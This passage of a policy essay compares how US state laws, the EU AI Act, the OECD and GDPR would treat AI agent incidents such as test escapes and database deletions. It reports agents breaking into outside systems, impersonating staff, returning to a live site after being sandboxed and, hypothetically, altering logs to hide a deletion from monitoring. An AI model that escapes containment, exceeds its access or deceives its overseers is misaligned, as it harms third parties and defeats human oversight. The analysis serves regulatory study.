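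The exclusion is fairly narrow. It doesn't cover a model that deceives its developer during training, in a staging system or while doing internal work. As worded, it also doesn't cover deception in an evaluation designed to elicit some other behavior. OpenAI built its summer exercise to measure hacking, so the company could not easily rely on the exclusion if an agent falsified its transcript there to defeat OpenAI's monitoring.

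Two other conditions rule out most of the incidents that the exclusion does not. The model must deceive its own developer, so the fake identities an agent used against a software maintainer in AISI's tests would not count. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of California's AI safety law. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI, reports that state officials said the incident did not meet the mandatory reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been hurt, so a case for mandatory reporting would probably have had to rest on deception. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the gap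 a mistake.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

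### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law and has the same exclusion for evaluations. The main difference is the deadline, which is 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay reporting by declining to reach a conclusion. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

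LaRoche (2026) explains in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that Illinois has passed a similar law, which also requires an annual independent audit. He points out that all three states require developers to report certain incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep. For a test incident, the evidence is mostly transcripts and access logs, which a company may routinely delete.

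The state laws also leave out most companies that use agents. The shop doesn't train frontier models, so none of these laws require it to report anything its agent does. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that openly available models and agents also need independent incident reporting. They note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to run in unconstrained environments.

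### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines a serious incident by its results, so a near miss doesn't qualify, however alarming the agent's conduct. The AI system must have directly or indirectly caused a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

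The Act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which means temporarily trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The shop is testing in real-world conditions if it lets a trial version of its agent handle 50 real customers' orders, but it can probably rely on the exclusion if the agent handles only invented orders in staging.

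The incidents of summer 2026 don't fit neatly into either category. The companies meant to run closed exercises, which supports applying the exclusion, but the agents acted on live systems that belonged to other people. An accidental escape isn't obviously a "test" in real-world conditions, since nobody planned to try the agents out there. A company may also have trouble claiming the exclusion for a model that is already on sale. OpenAI's exercise involved both a research model it never intended to release and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product.

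The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the research exemption excluded such testing from the law. On 4 December Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation could settle how far the exemption extends, but an event would still count as a serious incident only if one of the listed harms were shown. In the Hugging Face case, the most likely of those harms may be the exposure of private data, if it breached EU data-protection law.

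Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

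The company's initial judgment of severity therefore affects how soon the authorities hear about an incident. If it classes a break-in as property damage instead of a cybersecurity breach, it gets ten more days to report it. The Code partly compensates by requiring signatories to look for incidents, for instance by following media reports and giving users and third parties a clear way to report them.

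GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. This doesn't resolve the dispute over the exclusion, because a company can notify a regulator without accepting that it had to. GovAI also criticises the EU's rules because they don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

### The OECD's incidents and hazards

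The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, doesn't regulate companies, but governments borrow its definitions. In those definitions, a hazard becomes an incident when it causes harm. The types of harm that count are much the same as those in the EU's list, plus harm to communities. Both definitions cover the development of an AI system as well as its use, so an event before release can count as a hazard or an incident.

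A duty to report only incidents as the OECD defines them would be what RadarFirst (2026) calls "harms-only" reporting, and a duty to report hazards as well would be "harms+hazards" reporting. RadarFirst advises companies to be ready to show what they knew and when.

The OECD monitor lists the PocketOS deletion as an incident because the harm was "realized, not just potential", and cites the loss of reservations and customer records. By the same reasoning, the event would have been a hazard at most if the volume had held only staging data. The classification is not an official OECD view, and a language model wrote the explanation. The entry also lists PocketOS's industry as real estate, but the company makes software for car-rental firms.

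### One deletion under every set of rules

Suppose the shop tells its agent to clear out old test orders in staging, and the agent deletes the whole database, which holds copies of 50,000 real customers' names and addresses. Production is untouched, nobody outside the shop sees the copies, and engineers rebuild the database overnight.

| Text | Can an event outside production count? | Does this deletion count? |
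|---|---|---|
| US agencies' key practices | Yes, in development, evaluation or use | Yes, if the deletion is "significant", but reporting is voluntary |
| Older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident | Yes, with no exception for test systems | Probably, though the shop had given the agent its access |
| White House disclosure demand | Yes, judging by the incidents that led to it | Probably not for the shop, since the demand is addressed to AI developers |
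| California's SB 53 | Yes, for four extreme kinds of incident | No. The shop isn't a frontier developer and nobody was hurt |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, for the same four kinds | No, for the same reasons |
| EU AI Act | Only if the exclusion for testing doesn't apply | No, because there was no serious harm of a listed kind |
| OECD definitions | Yes, including during development | A hazard, if it could plausibly have led to harm |

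The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is older and doesn't mention agents, but it may affect the shop more than any of these. It defines a personal data breach to include a breach of security that leads to the accidental destruction of personal data, with no exception for test copies. The shop must document every breach and notify the authorities within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The shop could argue that it had no breach, since the originals survived. Even if it did, deleting spare copies puts customers at little risk, so an internal record would probably be enough.

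If the agent instead sends the 50,000 records to an outsider and leaves the database intact, staging looks unchanged, but the shop very likely has to notify the data-protection authority and may have to tell its customers. SB 53 still doesn't apply.

If the deletion happens at a frontier developer, and the agent alters the logs to hide it from the company's monitoring, California's fourth category becomes relevant. The developer would have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Most people would probably say one deleted staging database didn't demonstrate that, though the altered logs would worry them more than the deletion.

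### Thresholds based on harm

Almost all of these rules rely on the company to notice an event and decide whether it meets the reporting threshold. When the threshold is harm, a company that investigates less will find fewer incidents to report.

Suppose two developers each have 100 test runs in which an agent reached the internet without permission, and in five of them it damaged someone else's system. The first developer investigates all 100 runs and reports five incidents. The second investigates only ten, chosen at random, and has a 58% chance of finding no damage. If it finds none, it can truthfully tell the regulator that it knows of no reportable incident, and it will look safer than the first.

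There is reason to think many events go unnoticed. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. GovAI observes that although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, the public learned of the known cases through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, government evaluators and companies that agents had broken into.

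New York's "reasonable belief" standard helps once a company has the facts, but it doesn't require the company to look for them. The EU Code's requirement to monitor outside sources does more to uncover incidents, as do the provisions in California and New York that let members of the public report them. None of these measures would have revealed a harmless staging deletion, because only the company's staff could have seen it.

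GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That would remove much of the incentive not to find harm. It would also have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable without any argument about bodily injury or deception.

### Thresholds that are too broad

A broad reporting duty could produce too many reports to review carefully. If a developer runs ten million agent tests a year, and agents significantly overstep their limits in one test out of 1,000, it would have 10,000 control incidents to report, or about 27 a day. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report a frontier developer files, and with that many, its staff could easily miss a serious one.

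A broad reporting duty might also discourage testing, because a developer that runs twice as many tests will file roughly twice as many reports. If regulators or journalists compare the totals, the more careful developer will look worse. Regulators could reduce this problem by collecting the number of test runs as well as incidents, and by accepting monthly counts of routine near misses. They could then require individual reports only for events that reached an outsider or in which the agent concealed what it had done.

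California's exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception also protects testing. Without it, a developer that looked hard for deception would have more to report than one that never checked. But a developer could claim after the event that a test had been "designed to elicit" whatever the model did. A written test plan, dated before the run, would make that claim easy to check.

Companies may also withhold information because a candid report can hurt them. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, but officials can still pass them to the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal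 protection to developers that report early and candidly. Aircraft pilots in the United States have had similar protection since the 1970s. The protection must not excuse the harm itself, or a company could escape responsibility for a break-in by being the first to report it.

Some companies report incidents even when they have no duty to. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October 2026, in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, tried to attack the site, and impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, they recognised the copy and returned to the real site, twice. Nobody was harmed, and both organisations published accounts of the incident in November.

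Neely says no regulator required either account, and he attributes the openness to each organisation's certainty that the other would publish. He concedes that two reports are a weak basis for a general rule. His explanation also depends on a second party. When an agent wipes a staging database inside one company, nobody else has an account to publish, so outsiders will learn of it only if the company keeps a record and someone has the right to inspect it.
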